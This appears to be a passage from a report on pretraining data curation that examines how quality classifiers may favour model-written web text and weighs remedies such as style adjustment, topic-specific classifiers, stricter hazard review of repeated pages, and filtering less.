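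*Gaperon* trained its classifier on grades for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, without FineWeb-Edu's focus on schooling. Its experiment with hidden benchmark questions suggests that the choice of grading criteria strongly affects what a filter selects. Clarity, coherence and grammar are matters of presentation, and language models are good at all three. A grading prompt meant to reduce the preference for machine-written text would therefore cover only accuracy and depth, though the filter might then admit pages too muddled to teach a model much.

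Averaging several raters' grades dilutes a bias that only one of them has, but not one they share. Chen, Haldar and colleagues expect familiarity with model prose to be a shared bias, so they doubt that switching to a different model removes it. Classifiers trained on different material can disagree widely. When Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 domains with the most high-quality pages for each of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, only 368 appeared on both lists. Taking the average or lowest score, instead of the highest, as Nvidia did, would guard better against overrating but lose good pages that only one classifier recognizes.

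*Style adjustment.* A builder could estimate how much scores rise with model-like style and subtract it:

adjusted score = score − b × (page's style − average style)

Style is hard to measure. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of research papers, found that model-written papers were shorter, with shorter sentences, more varied vocabulary and longer words. Machine-written web pages may well differ from human-written ones in other ways. A style classifier can also learn the subject by accident. *Style or Content?* (2026) trained such classifiers with different amounts of shared content between the styles, then tested whether their internal representations could still be used to match texts by content. Matching accuracy fell below 0.2 by the twentieth pass through the data when the content fully overlapped, but stayed above 0.8 when there was no overlap.

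The matched versions from the audit have this overlap, so they would make good training data for a style score. They could also help choose b, since people's grades show how much of the reward is deserved. Without that information, the adjustment would penalize good writing.

Retraining the embedding might also reduce the preference. Xion and Nejdl reversed a search model's preference by changing its training text, but the method would need a separate test on a web filter, and it could overcorrect, making the filter favor human-written text.

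*Topic-specific thresholds.* Reflection AI wrote a separate grading prompt for each type of web text and trained separate quality classifiers for general English, science and code, but none for mathematics. Separate classifiers protect technical pages from a filter designed for general prose. Within a topic, though, style may affect scores more than before, so evaluating this remedy requires the audit's results for technical pages.

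*Review before repetition.* Developers have good reasons to repeat the pages they rank highest for quality. In *Olmo 3*, repeating pages according to their quality rank beat a flat cutoff at every level of repetition tested, and Reflection AI's schedule used roughly 10% less computing power than sampling the same pages evenly. Checking the repeated pages more strictly for hazards would keep this benefit. A hazardous page that appears seven times has the same expected weight as one that appears once only if its chance of passing the hazard filter is one seventh as high, for example 0.7% instead of 5%.

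The review can use a slow, expensive method because it covers few pages. If the top 5% of pages appear seven times each, as in the earlier example, checking them covers 35% of the training tokens. But the reviewer has to work well on real web pages, and a better test score doesn't guarantee that. When Anthropic added a second detector with a better test score to its weapons filter, the results got worse.

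Another option is to repeat pages according to how many copies the crawl contained instead of their quality scores. The training data for *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, repeats pages this way, from three times for those with two to five copies up to ten times for those with more than 1,000. This rule gives no extra weight to a model's one-off rewrite, however polished, but it gives a lot to a widely copied hazardous page.

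Excluding every page flagged by the detector in the second row of the sample-size table would reduce the model-written share from 24% to about 8.5%, but it would also remove 4.5% of the human-written pages. The remaining model-written pages would probably come disproportionately from the newest models, whose text open detectors catch least often. Exclusion also discards useful text, since model rewrites can make good training data.

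Using older crawls avoids the detector's errors, and the pool behind *DataComp-LM* alone contains 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. But a model trained only on older crawls would lack recent knowledge, and those crawls also contain many clear, hazardous explanations written by people.

### The case for filtering less

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the data at all. They varied both model size and the number of passes through the data to find the best result a dataset could give, however much computing power that took.

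Their main experiment used a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pre-2023 pool and five filtered versions of it. Three versions each used a single rule, for English, repetition or common words. The fourth imitated the rule-based cleaning of the RefinedWeb dataset and kept 13% of the tokens. The fifth added deduplication and the DCLM classifier and kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and measured how well these predicted three kinds of text, including FineWeb-Edu pages.

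Small models did better on filtered data. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to match those trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered sample produced better models than all five after enough training. The DCLM version was tiny, so the team also tried one with 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still produced better models.

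Unfiltered data takes longer to overtake filtered data when the sample is larger. For models with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered data overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the whole 240-trillion-token pool in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both methods gave a crossover near 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs (5 × 10²⁶), and ten times the level predicted by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

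The projection extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, so it could be badly off. It also compares unfiltered data only with the rule-cleaned version, so it doesn't show when a quality classifier would stop being useful.

Other evidence from practical scales also supports looser filtering, though to a lesser degree. In Reflection AI's tests, the best share of English web text to keep grew from the top 15% for the smallest models to the top 30% for the largest, and the company chose 45% for its final run. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a revised version of a paper on classifier-based filters by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, also recommends using filters to remove bad pages rather than to select a small set of the best ones. But a strict filter did better in one of the paper's experiments, where models trained on the top 1% from a second round of filtering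 answered 53.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for models trained on the top 20% from the first.

A looser filter limits how much the preference can change the data. A filter that keeps 45% of pages can make a favored kind at most 2.2 times as common, compared with 20 times for one that keeps 5%. Removing the quality filter eliminates the preference, but also the protection against spam and badly written pages. The corpus would then also contain every hazardous page that the hazard filter missed. In the earlier invented example, it would contain 6.5 distinct hazardous explanations instead of 1.1, although they would be half as concentrated. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text and answer questions, but not what dangerous knowledge they acquire.

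It is also unclear whether their result holds for a web full of model-written pages. The models coped well with obvious junk. Adding documents with shuffled words even helped the larger ones. False statements in normal-looking text are a different matter, and Mohri and colleagues derive a simple condition for when filtering helps with them:

improvement = −log(P + (1 − P) × R)

P is the share of relevant examples in the data that give the right answer. R is the factor by which filtering multiplies the ratio of wrong examples to right ones. Filtering helps only if R is below 1, and it helps little if P is already high. One study found that, for four academic subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. But its pool predates most model-written text, and the study leaves open whether more of it would do harm. A classifier that rewards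 fluent errors could have an R above 1, which would make it worse than no filter.

### If builders want the preference

Many dataset builders want clear model-written text enough to produce it themselves. Niklaus and colleagues released 486 billion tokens of rewritten web pages and put Nvidia's effort at two trillion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewriting method that is part of the system that produced a seven-trillion-token training set for a commercial model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a model rewrote crawled pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English, which the paper likens to aggressive filtering. On the view that such text is desirable, a classifier that favors it works as intended, and the way to address dangerous knowledge is to improve the hazard filter.

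This is mostly right for hazards. In the earlier invented example, 13 of every million kept pages are hazardous explanations. Removing the classifier's preference for model-written pages lowers that to 11. Halving the hazard filter's miss rate lowers it to 6.5, because the filter also catches more of the human-written hazardous pages, and it doesn't sacrifice the clarity that makes the text useful.

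The objection is weaker for pages that the builder didn't commission. A builder that rewrites its own data chooses the sources, the prompt and the model, but it doesn't control how a stranger's model-written page was produced, and that page may be wrong, shallow or deliberately misleading. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could restyle harmful pages to get them past a quality filter. Even a builder that wants model-written text needs to know whether the classifier scores it highly for its substance or its style.

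If a hazardous page gets past the hazard filter and scores well for quality, a pipeline that deliberately rewrites pages, like Nvidia's, may turn it into five new texts, each clearer than the original. The hazard filter should therefore run before the rewriting step and again on its output.
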